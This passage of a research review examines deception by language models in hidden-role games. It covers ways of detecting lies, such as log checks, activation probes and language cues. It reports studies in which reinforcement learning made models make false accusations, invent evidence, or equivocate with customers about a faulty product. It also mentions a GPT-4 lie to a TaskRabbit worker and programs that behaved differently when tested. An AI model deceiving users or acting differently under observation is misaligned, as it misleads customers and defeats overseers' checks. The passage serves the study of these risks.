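Checking statements also misses deception without words. An impostor who pretends to do a task, as some did in Ahn and colleagues' Minecraft games, makes no claim to check. A log can record some relevant actions, such as a Duck reporting its own victim's body, but someone has to decide which were meant to mislead.

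To separate lies from errors, a researcher needs evidence of what the speaker believed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes is false, even if it happens to be true. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The text it has been given contains clear evidence for it.
- The model says so when nothing gives it a reason to say otherwise.
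- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

They relied mainly on the first kind for their dataset, which includes Among Us games run with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software. A statement counts as a knowing falsehood if it contradicts something established earlier in the transcript. Language models then checked the labels, and the researchers estimate that 0.74% of labels across the whole dataset are wrong.

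This rule correctly labels Orange's claim a lie, because Orange's own prompt records the killing. But it could also label Blue's mistake a lie if Blue's prompt records where Green was. Yuan and colleagues gave their Geese a running record of the rooms they had visited and the players they had met, and the Geese still made claims that contradicted what had happened. A claim that contradicts the prompt is good evidence of lying but not proof, because a model can overlook or confuse what its prompt contains. The second kind of evidence would help here. If Blue still placed Green in Storage when questioned privately, with nothing at stake, the claim was probably a mistake.

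The definition deliberately leaves out misleading truths, so Orange's evasive remark about Storage doesn't count.

### What listeners conclude

A game log doesn't show whether anyone believed a lie. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) tried to measure how convincing deception is and to compare models with people. They ran 35 games of Mafia, on which Werewolf is based, with copies of GPT-4o in all ten seats, two of them as mafia. Each copy could send a message or wait at any moment, so there was no fixed speaking order, as in human play. For comparison, they used transcripts of 28 earlier games between people recruited online.

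GPT-4-Turbo judged the transcripts, with no human judges. It was given each one up to the end of a given day, with the players' roles removed, and predicted which two players were mafia. Kao and colleagues treated a lower success rate as a sign of better deception. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo correctly identified at least one mafia player, with the number of transcripts in brackets.

| Transcript up to | Games between models | Games between people |
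| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | 31% (35) | 46% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51% (35) | 57% (28) |
| Day 3 | 69% (32) | 74% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (9) | 63% (8) |
| All days | 52.3% (111) | 58.6% (87) |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |

It identified both mafia players in 8.1% of the transcripts from models and 12.6% of those from people. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do, but the data are too weak to support this. The standard error of the 6.3-point difference would be about 7 points even if all 198 transcripts were independent, and they are not, because each game supplies several. The human games also had slightly fewer players on average, so random guessing succeeds more often on them, which accounts for 2.5 points of the difference. The order reverses on day 4, but there are too few games for that to mean much.

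The two sets of transcripts also differ in length, with a reported average of roughly 30,000 words for a game between models and about 430 for a game between people. Kao and colleagues argue that length was not a handicap, because GPT-4-Turbo did better when it had more days to read. But later days also add votes and deaths, which are useful evidence regardless of the conversation's length. A fairer test would shorten the models' messages, or have people and models play in the same games.

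GPT-4-Turbo was also an outside reader, so its later conclusions may not match what the players believed at the time. Mirakhor's method of asking players during the game is more direct, and crewmates' stated probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched how often the suspects were impostors. But a change in belief does not show what caused it, since Blue's honest mistake about Green could mislead the meeting as badly as Orange's lie.

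### How players talk

If liars used distinctive language, a listener could catch them without knowing the facts. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for such signs in 5,404 public speeches from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. They counted words from 12 categories, such as certainty and aggression, and fitted the following equation for each:

score = baseline for the model + β × (1 for a wolf, 0 otherwise) + λ × length of the speech.

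The score is roughly the number of matching words per 100. β is the difference in score between wolves and other players, after controlling for which model spoke and how long it spoke.

Differences between roles can also be mistaken for signs of deception. A seer has inspections to report and an ordinary villager does not, so the two talk differently although both are on the good side. A simple text classifier was 89.8% accurate at distinguishing villagers from good players with special roles, so its 85.7% accuracy at distinguishing wolves from good players may reflect differences in role rather than deception. Cui and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with only ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers. Both columns below adjust for model and length.

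| Type of language | β, all wolves and all good players | β, ordinary wolves and villagers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | +0.079 | +0.074 |
| Uncertainty | +0.081 | +0.072 |
| Logical reasoning | +0.072 | +0.056 |
| Negation | +0.034 | +0.015 (not significant) |
| Aggression | −0.066 | −0.122 |
| Emotional intensity | +0.145 | +0.139 |

Most of the associations remain after controlling for speech length, but the difference in negation is no longer distinguishable from chance and the difference in aggression nearly doubles. The control is imperfect because the platform cuts speeches off at 240 characters, and more than a fifth of them reached or nearly reached that limit.

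The differences are also tiny. An ordinary wolf used about one extra certainty word per 1,350 words, far too few to identify an individual liar. Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty, so they did not simply sound more confident or more nervous.

The result for emotional intensity depends almost entirely on one word, *tai* ("too"), without which β falls from 0.139 to 0.002. One wolf, for example, called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is a judgement about evidence and needn't express emotion. Three people who rated 392 of the speeches also found wolves more emotional, but their ratings correlated at only 0.157 with the word count. They also found that wolves explained themselves at greater length, presented themselves as more trustworthy and talked more about themselves.

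Cui and colleagues did not check whether any statement was true. A wolf can state facts and a villager can be wrong, so their results describe how players in each role talk. In a follow-up experiment, six models wrote speeches for the same points in the same public conversations, first as a villager and then as a wolf told to speak like a villager. The wolf versions contained more words expressing certainty (+0.164). Since the public conversation was identical, the new instructions must have caused the change, but the experiment can't separate the effect of being a wolf from the effect of being told to imitate somebody else.

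### What happens inside the model

A model that lies may still represent the truth internally. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso looked for evidence of this with probes, small classifiers trained on the internal activity of Microsoft's Phi-4. For each example, they recorded the activity halfway through the network's 40 layers, over the last ten tokens (words or parts of words). They trained the probes on contrasting examples from outside the game Among Us, such as answers given under instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then tested them on the game itself, where GPT-4o-mini had scored each player's output for lying and deception.

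They varied how much text the model received before they measured its activity. The table gives the AUROC for detecting deception.

| Text in the prompt | All actions | Speech only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Also the player's private reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Also the user prompt | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| Also the system prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 |

About 77% of the actions were not speech, and the probe detected little from those alone. It scored highly on speech, but that doesn't show that it detects lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that their label for deception closely follows the impostor role, so a probe that recognised impostors would score well even when the impostors told the truth. Their results are consistent with this, since the AUROC was 0.99 for deception but only 0.94 for lying.

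If the prompt contained only what the player said, the model had no record of the game that the statement could contradict, so the probe that scored 0.984 must have been responding to something in the wording, as a text classifier could.

A high AUROC can also hide poor performance in use. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use software tools instead of playing games, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases when its threshold gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. In a long game with mostly honest remarks, even a 1% rate would produce many false accusations. The probe also used the activity of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read transcripts produced by another, Gemini, so the probe could not have been detecting what Gemini privately believed.

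A stronger test is to change the internal activity and see whether behaviour changes with it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two features of the activity that indicated deception well, but altering them did not make the model lie less. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports more success with Llama 3.3 70B. Pushing both impostors' activity in a direction associated with honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with another. Neither method measurably reduced the model's general abilities, so the impostors probably didn't lose because the model had become less capable. But the win rate doesn't show how the impostors' behaviour changed. They may have stopped lying, stopped equivocating or admitted who they were.

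### Which remarks each measure can tell apart

No single measure separates all four kinds of remark, but some measures work well together. In the opening example, the game log would show that Green was never in Storage, and Orange's prompt would show that Orange had enough information to know this. A private question with nothing at stake could then reveal whether Blue or Orange had made a mistake. Identifying equivocation would still require judging what a true remark was meant to suggest. The table shows whether each measure can distinguish a lie from the other three kinds.

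| Measure | From role-play | From an honest error | From equivocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rates and Elo ratings | No | No | No |
| Speakers' own labels | In principle, but villagers and werewolves gave similar answers | Yes, if speakers report their beliefs accurately | In principle, from the type they select |
| Claims checked against the game log | Yes, if the lie is checkable | Only by assuming that impostors lie and crewmates err | Yes, but equivocation passes as true or unverifiable |
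| Claims checked against the speaker's prompt | Yes, if the prompt contains the truth | Usually, unless the speaker overlooked the evidence | Yes, but the definition leaves equivocation out |
| Judgements by an outside reader | No: they concern roles | No | No |
| Players' reported beliefs | No: they show only the effect | No | No |
| Word counts | No: they follow the role | No | No |
| Probes | Not shown, because the labels follow the role | Not shown | Not shown |

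## What training on deceptive games does to language models

Researchers increasingly train language models on hidden-role games because the rules determine the winner, so nobody has to grade the conversations. A model that learns to mislead other players in this way might also become less honest elsewhere. An impostor's false alibi in Among Us harms nobody outside the game, but the model that produced it may also answer questions from customers, who have not agreed to play.

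### From games to wider harm

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues treat deception in games as a warning. One of their examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game *StarCraft II*, which learned to send troops to one place as a distraction while preparing to attack another. They argue that even a program that plays only one game can be a risk, because the research behind it develops capabilities that can spread to other products and to models that anyone can download. They also suggest that successors to Cicero could advise politicians and business leaders and make politics and business more deceptive than anyone intended. Scimex's *Byte-size lies*, a news summary of their work, mentions possible "breakthroughs in deceptive AI capabilities".

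Park and colleagues want regulators to treat any AI system capable of deception as high-risk by default, even one built for a single game. They think an ethics board might have persuaded Meta to use a collaborative game instead of Diplomacy.

The later survey of the same name, *AI Deception*, calls deception by AI an "empirically demonstrated risk". But evidence that models deceive people is not evidence that games taught them to. For language models trained on games, that conclusion needs three premises:

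1. Rewarding a model for winning makes it mislead other players more.
2. The skill it acquires carries over to other tasks.
3. Its readiness to mislead carries over too, including to people who are not playing a game.

A model's ability to deceive and its tendency to try need separate tests. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) call these capability and propensity in *Lessons from a Chimp*. A fraudster needs only a capable model because he can tell it to lie, but a company whose assistant misleads customers without instructions has a problem with propensity.

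### Rewarding wins

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested all three premises to some extent. Their main subject was Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights. They trained it on three games in which a hidden side tries to escape discovery by a majority:

- Werewolf, with two werewolves and four villagers.
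- Undercover, in which four players describe a secret word, such as "vacuum cleaner", and two hidden players have a related word, such as "lawn mower".
- Insider, in which players find a secret word by asking yes/no questions and then try to identify the one player who knew it from the start.

He and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the winners' turns in 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o or Gemma-3-27B. The winners came from both sides, so the examples included turns by hidden players who won.

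Reinforcement learning followed. The model took one seat, copies of the imitation-trained model filled its teammates' seats, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. For each update, the researchers dealt 36 starting positions and played each of them eight times. They scored each game relative to the other seven from the same position:

advantage = (result − average of the eight results) ÷ standard deviation of the eight results.

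If the model wins two of the eight games, each win has an advantage of 1.73 and each loss has one of −0.58. Training then makes all the model's turns in the two wins more likely and all its turns in the six losses less likely. A false accusation that helped win a game becomes more common, and so does a pointless remark from the same game. Penalties discouraged unreadable output and drifting too far from the imitation-trained model, but nothing in the reward depended on whether a statement was true.

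After 180 updates, the model won 81.1% of its matches against Gemma-3-27B in the three training games, up from 33.3% before any training and 56.7% after imitation. To see how its talk had changed, He and colleagues had four versions of the model play from the same 720 starting positions, which also covered three games it had not trained on. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then labelled the public statements made by the model's side. It had access to every player's role and private information, but not to which version was playing or who had won. The table shows shares of the hidden players' speeches.

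| Hidden players' speeches | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuse a player they know to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| State a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Tell a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

In one Resistance game, a spy said of a loyal player, "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious." Robert can object, but nothing in the record of the game can disprove a suspicion. A false claim about how somebody voted is much riskier, because the other players saw the vote. He et al. conclude that reinforcement learning changed how hidden players deceived, not how much. The figures roughly fit this. Between imitation and the last update, false accusations rose by 18 percentage points, while known falsehoods and white lies fell by a combined 13 points. These changes can't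 simply be added together, because a speech can have more than one label.

The fall in known falsehoods excludes Undercover. He and colleagues left the game out of that row because its hidden players often copied the majority's descriptions, as though they had the majority's word. After 180 updates, they did this in half of their speeches. Part of the earlier fall may also reflect fewer mistakes, since imitation cut incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%, and a hidden player who contradicts its own information may be confused rather than lying.

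Other researchers had less success with the same kind of reward. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained a single player in each of six games, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to only 0.39, and most of the other games showed little lasting improvement. They blame the reward, because a win also depends on luck and other players' mistakes, and a player can make a well-judged remark and still lose.

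The method used by He and colleagues removes some of this noise by comparing games from the same starting position, and imitation gave their model a better start. Either difference could explain why their training worked, but neither study tested them separately.

### Rewarding influence

Models learned to mislead more reliably when Zhang and colleagues rewarded them directly for misleading. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf's team wins. The researchers let the Minion choose a target other than the Werewolf and rewarded it when the other players voted for that target. All five models they trained improved. For DeepSeek-7B, the share of votes that hit the target rose by 28.7% and the Werewolf's team won 48% more often. For Qwen3-4B, the increases were only 2.1% and 4.1%. Four repeat runs with a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced gains of between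 7% and 26.3%.

A reward for influence can also lead honest players to lie. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Before the discussion and after each message, the program asked every living crewmate whom they would vote for. Let B be the sum of the probabilities that they gave to the true impostor. The reward for a crewmate's message was

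B after the message − B before the message,

and the impostor's reward had the opposite sign. Suppose that three crewmates give the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and that a message raises these to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. B rises from 0.9 to 1.6, so a crewmate earns 0.7 for the message. The crewmate earns the same amount whether the evidence in it is real or invented.

Crewmates trained in this way won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the results of the game. They accused players directly and cited evidence, but they sometimes made the evidence up. A crewmate who correctly suspects Green might falsely report seeing Green walk away from the body, which gives listeners a more accurate belief about who the impostor is. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend that future work optimise for truthfulness. They don't say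 how often crewmates made up evidence, so this shows only that rewarding models for persuading others of the truth can lead them to lie.

Their early experiments also show that a reward for winning does not reliably produce either honesty or deception. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. Only the impostor spoke, so the crewmates won nearly every game. The researchers stopped this by including one crewmate that did not learn and so could not adopt the convention.

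### How far the skill carries over

He and colleagues tested their model on three games it had never played. Its win rate against Gemma-3-27B rose from 39.7% after imitation to 54.4% after 180 updates, so some of what it had learned carried over to new rules. Not all of this improvement was skill at deception. In Resistance, spies can sabotage missions by secretly playing a "fail" card, which helps them win whatever the other players believe. The model's spies did so 98% of the time after 180 updates, up from 64% after imitation.

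A game of Chameleon illustrates the deception involved. Four players, the Citizens, know a secret word, and the fifth, the Chameleon, has to hide that it doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue. The model, playing the Chameleon, gave the clue "wool", which a Citizen had already used. It then repeated, almost word for word, the other players' complaint that Laura's clue, "south", was an outlier. All five players voted against Laura, including Laura herself. The deception worked, but it required little more than copying, and the opponents were weak.

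He and colleagues also tested the trained model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played in training, to find out whether it had learned to beat players in general or only Gemma-3-27B. The table shows the trained model's win rates over all six games.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden side against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
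| Hidden side against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority side against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority side against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |

Imitation helped the hidden side against both opponents. Reinforcement learning added more than 22 percentage points against Gemma-3-27B but nothing against Qwen3.8-27B, the new opponent. Each figure comes from 360 games, so a gain of a few points could have been missed, but not one of 22 points. The majority side kept its gains against Qwen3.8-27B. Zhang and colleagues also found that skills useful for catching liars carried over to other opponents. They rewarded the good side in nine-player Werewolf for identifying roles and coordinating votes, and the trained team won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine different models.

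The contrast may arise because evidence such as a voting record means much the same whoever is playing, whereas a lie has to suit its listener. Gemma-3-27B may have easily believed copied accusations that Qwen3.8-27B ignored. He and colleagues suspect that a model would need to train against a wider range of opponents to learn deceptive strategies that work on new ones. If so, their result is only partly reassuring, because a developer could easily supply that range.

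Longer training made the models worse at playing hidden roles, even against Gemma-3-27B. Between 180 and 240 updates, Resistance spies fell from 52 wins in 60 games to 27, and Chameleons fell from 58 to 40. One Chameleon said it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed its own clue as the secret word. False accusations became more common over the same period, so a rising rate of deception does not necessarily mean greater skill.

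In a tournament of 17 games, reinforcement learning improved the ratings of models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters. The gains came mainly from hidden-role games and, for the smallest and largest models, from bargaining. None of the three improved significantly in the bluffing category. What they learned therefore seems fairly narrow, although even the largest of these models is far weaker than the best current ones.

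Games can contribute to harm elsewhere even if the skills models learn from them do not carry over. Anyone who can measure how a message changes people's decisions could adapt the Minion's reward to train a model to influence customers or voters directly. Zhang and colleagues warn that the methods they used to improve coordination could also produce strategic deception. This supports Park and colleagues' concern about the spread of research more than it supports fear of game-playing models themselves.

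Deception can also arise in other tasks for the same reason as in games. Park and colleagues describe a simulated evolution experiment in which a safety test removed programs that copied themselves too quickly. The programs evolved to copy themselves slowly during the test and quickly at other times, because the test favoured programs that behaved differently under observation.

### Whether the readiness carries over

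He and colleagues looked for changes outside games using AI-LieDar, a test in which a model plays an assistant with an incentive to conceal bad news. In one case, a person asks the assistant about a product with a faulty zipper. GPT-6-Luna played the person asking and judged the answers in 290 dialogues for each version of Qwen3-4B. A "partial lie" means that the assistant concealed something or equivocated.

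| Assistant's answers | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Outright falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

After training on deceptive games, this model told customers half as many outright lies as before. But reinforcement learning mostly replaced the outright lies with partial ones, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly from its level after imitation training.

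A customer may not benefit much from this change. The untrained model denied the zipper fault outright ("I can confidently say there are no known issues"), but an assistant that evades the subject can leave the customer with the same false belief and weaker grounds for complaint later. The trained model would also appear much more honest on a test that counts only false statements, though it answered truthfully in fewer than a quarter of dialogues.

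He and colleagues think that the model's preference for claims nobody can refute carried over from the games. The two changes look alike, with fewer checkable falsehoods and more misleading talk that is hard to check. But the study doesn't include a model trained in the same way on games without deception, so it can't show that deception in the games caused the change. Another possible cause is that the model said less. After imitation, its replies were about half as long as before, and after reinforcement learning it did nothing on about 4% of its turns, compared with 0.1% after imitation. A shorter answer is less likely to contain a false claim and more likely to leave something out.

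The result also comes from a single training run. He and colleagues repeated the training ten times with a lighter version of the method, but they used those runs to check behaviour that a program can count, such as votes and copied speeches. They did not report AI-LieDar results or rates of false accusations for the ten runs.

The improvement after imitation is harder to explain. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned restraint. In Chameleon, for example, Citizens gave away the secret word in 90% of their speeches before imitation and only 28% afterwards. But learning to keep a secret should make an assistant more likely to hide a faulty zipper. The model may instead have picked up more general habits from the stronger models whose turns it copied.

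### Dishonesty learned from wrong answers

Other research gives more reason to worry about imitation. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow area leads to bad behaviour in many others. They trained models on incorrect medical advice, insecure computer code and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and tested their honesty. In the main test, they first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to answer differently, such as selling a product that contains harmful substances. The model counted as dishonest if it contradicted its earlier answer.

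Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.9 for honesty on one part of this test after training on correct mathematics, and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. When Hu and colleagues added even 1% of incorrect medical answers to an ordinary training set, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by about 8%.

The effect was less clear on a second benchmark, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's deception rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad data. It was 25.7% after training on ordinary data alone, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

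Hu and colleagues show that narrow training can affect honesty in unrelated situations, so it is reasonable to test whether training on games does too. None of their training data came from games, so they don't show that games have this effect. The wrong medical answers were also addressed to people who apparently wanted help, and nothing in the conversation made falsehoods acceptable. In Werewolf, a model lies after a prompt that assigns its role and explains the rules, so it could learn to lie only in that setting. Training on game transcripts without the rules and roles might be closer to Hu and colleagues' experiment.

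The imitation stage in He and colleagues' study is a more direct test. The model copied winning turns by hidden players and then told fewer outright lies on AI-LieDar. Although this stage used only one small model, the result is evidence against the assumption that copying lies from a game has the same effect as copying bad medical advice.

### Anecdotes, controls and talk of intentions

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", or covertly pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected many such feats but did not work out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers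 had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI scheming. They argue that it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theories, and attributes beliefs and desires to models without good evidence. They say they take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

Much of this applies to Park and colleagues' survey, which relies on striking cases. In one, GPT-4 pretended to have a vision impairment to persuade a worker hired through TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher gave GPT-4 hints but stress that nobody suggested lying. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that without a public transcript nobody can tell what other encouragement the model received.

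The 2026 experiments largely address the complaint about anecdotes. He et al. counted false accusations across hundreds of games instead of picking out a few, and did not tell the labeller which version of the model was involved. They checked 40 of the labels themselves and agreed with all 16 that concerned false accusations or white lies. Zhang et al. repeated their vote-steering experiment and reported every run.

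The study only partly resolves the complaint about controls. Summerfield and colleagues object that a model in an invented scenario may lie because the scenario practically instructs it to. This objection applies to both Werewolf and AI-LieDar, so lying in them reveals little about a model's propensity to lie elsewhere. But every version of Qwen3-4B faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios alone can't explain why later versions equivocated more. Training must have contributed to the change, but the study lacks a comparison that would connect it to deception in particular.

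Summerfield and colleagues also say that a deceiver must privately keep track of the facts while misleading somebody. For each hidden player, He and colleagues infer this from what the player had been told. That inference is reasonable when a werewolf accuses a villager, but less so when a small model misstates an earlier vote, since the model may have made a mistake.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't make an actor likely to rob anyone, which is a good reason not to infer an assistant's honesty from how it plays a werewolf. But training a model to play deceptive roles might still change how it behaves outside them. A test such as AI-LieDar can investigate this, although the assistant is playing a role there too.

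He and colleagues write that their agents "favor" accusations that other players cannot refute from the game's record. Their counts support the claim that training made such accusations more common. To establish that the agents choose these accusations because nobody can check them, researchers would have to vary what the other players can check and see whether the accusations change.

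## Designing cooperative systems whose members could deceive

Suppose two bakeries each use an AI agent to buy flour from the same mill, which sells 100 sacks a week for twelve weeks. If the agents bid against each other, the price rises and each bakery makes a profit of 10 a week. If they first agree to take 50 sacks each, each bakery pays less and makes 14. Both agents therefore want a deal, but each wants more than half the flour, and neither knows how much the other's bakery needs.

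If one company owned both bakeries, its designer could give the agents a shared score. Hanabi is scored this way, so Ataraxos had no reason to mislead a teammate. With separate owners, the agents' interests partly conflict, so cheap talk such as "We need 70 sacks this week" can convey only limited information. The designer then has to change something else, such as what happens to an agent that breaks its word or what an agent scores for misleading its partner.

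### Contracts and punishment

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, studied this problem in Diplomacy. They took agents that had learned to play without talking and let them make contracts about the next turn, each of which limits both sides to certain moves. The agents used one of two protocols:

- Under Mutual Proposal, a pair of agents can agree only to peace, which means that neither attacks the other or helps anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both propose it.
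- Under Propose-Choose, an agent can offer each of the others a contract that fixes every move the two of them will make. Each agent then picks one of the contracts it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal only if they pick the same one.

The agents judge a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. Under Propose-Choose, they look for the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains, a rule called the Nash bargaining solution. If the bakeries split the flour equally, each gains 4, for a product of 16. If a 65–35 split gave profits of 18 and 11, the gains would be 8 and 1 and the product 8, so the agents would prefer the equal split.

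When contracts were binding, Diplomacy agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as non-negotiating agents under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Promises are not binding under the game's standard rules, so Kramár and colleagues added Conditional Deviators, which make the same contracts, assume their partners will keep them, and break them whenever another move looks better. These agents won two to three times as often as negotiators that always kept their contracts.

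The researchers tried two defences. A Binary Negotiator makes no further deals with an agent that has broken a contract with it. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the offender lose. It chooses the move that maximises

V<sub>own</sub> − αV<sub>offender</sub>,

where each V is a player's estimated chance of winning and α, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight on punishment. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some line-ups reversed it. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, deviators won much less often than they did.

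Punishment can also change the behaviour of a deviator that learns. Suppose an agent can make 20 instead of 14 in one week by secretly ordering extra flour, a gain of 6. If its partner then refuses all further deals, the agent makes 10 in each remaining week, 4 less than if it had cooperated. If the partner instead punishes it by bidding up the price, the agent makes 6 a week, 8 less than if it had cooperated, and the partner makes 8.

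| Partner's response to a breach | Offender's loss in each remaining week | When a breach pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps making deals | 0 | Every week |
| Refuses further deals | 4 | In the last two weeks |
| Punishes | 8 | In the last week only |

A Learned Deviator in Diplomacy timed its breaches in much the same way. It keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach exceeds one threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate falls below another. Kramár and colleagues searched for the best pair of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, running over 40,000 games for each pair.

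| Best Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Kramár and colleagues conclude that punishment made communication almost entirely truthful, and the deviator did keep 99.8% of its contracts. But it broke the few that it gained most by breaking, and it won about 53% of the games in which it broke one. A partner that relied on its overall record would trust it too much when it was most likely to cheat.

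The deviator could also learn little else, since it could choose only when to start cheating. It could not hide a breach, because Diplomacy reveals every move. But a bakery's agent might order extra flour under another name, and its partner would not know there was anything to punish. Sanctioning Agents also ignore the reason for a breach. If Cicero made a promise it meant to keep but broke it after replanning, they would punish it as severely as for a planned betrayal.

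Punishment also lowers the punisher's own earnings. In the bakery example, the partner makes 8 a week while punishing but could make 10 by bidding for itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, because its members can gain slightly by breaking contracts themselves or by no longer punishing others. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, could make cooperation more stable. For the bakeries, this would mean having no known final week.

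### Removing the incentive to mislead

Punishment leaves the agent with an incentive to cheat whenever it can escape punishment. Ward and colleagues proposed changing the agent's objective instead, so that it has no incentive to achieve its goals through another agent's false belief. The general method comes from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022).

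The method starts from a causal diagram of the kind that Ward and colleagues use. An agent can have an incentive to control something if the diagram contains a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to its payoff. The designer marks part of the situation as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. In the bakery example, the delicate part is what the other agent believes. Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration and ā a default action that the designer trusts. The agent then scores a as

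payoff(a, with Z as it would have been after ā).

Suppose a bakery needs 50 sacks and its agent claims to need 70. The partner believes the claim and accepts the 65–35 split, which raises the liar's profit from 14 to 18. With truthful reporting as the default, the new objective calculates the profit as though the partner had heard the truth. The lie then scores 14, the same as an honest report, so the agent has no reason to tell it.

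The same calculation applies to the war game, in which a weak S defends so that T will not attack. If the objective fixes T's decision in advance, the 2 points that S gets when T holds back no longer depend on what S does. S gets the remaining point for defending when strong or retreating when weak, so it does best by acting honestly. S then earns 2.8 on average instead of 2.9, while T's average rises from 0.9 to 1.

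In the war game, S has a separate reason to retreat when weak, but the bakery's agent has no separate reason to report its needs accurately. Under the new objective, a true report, a false one and a random number all score the same. Honest communication, like deception, works by changing what the listener believes, so an objective that ignores this effect removes the motive for both. The designer would have to add a direct reward for accuracy or leave the agent no choice about what it reports.

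Farquhar and colleagues illustrate another limit with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points but is blocked by a person, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent takes the long path. But when the researchers made 10% of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident, then deliberately took the now-clear short path. Similarly, a bakery's agent that never tries to mislead its partner might still profit from a misunderstanding and would have no incentive to correct it.

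Removing an incentive also does not prevent side effects. In a simulated recommendation system, three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They consider stability hard to prove.

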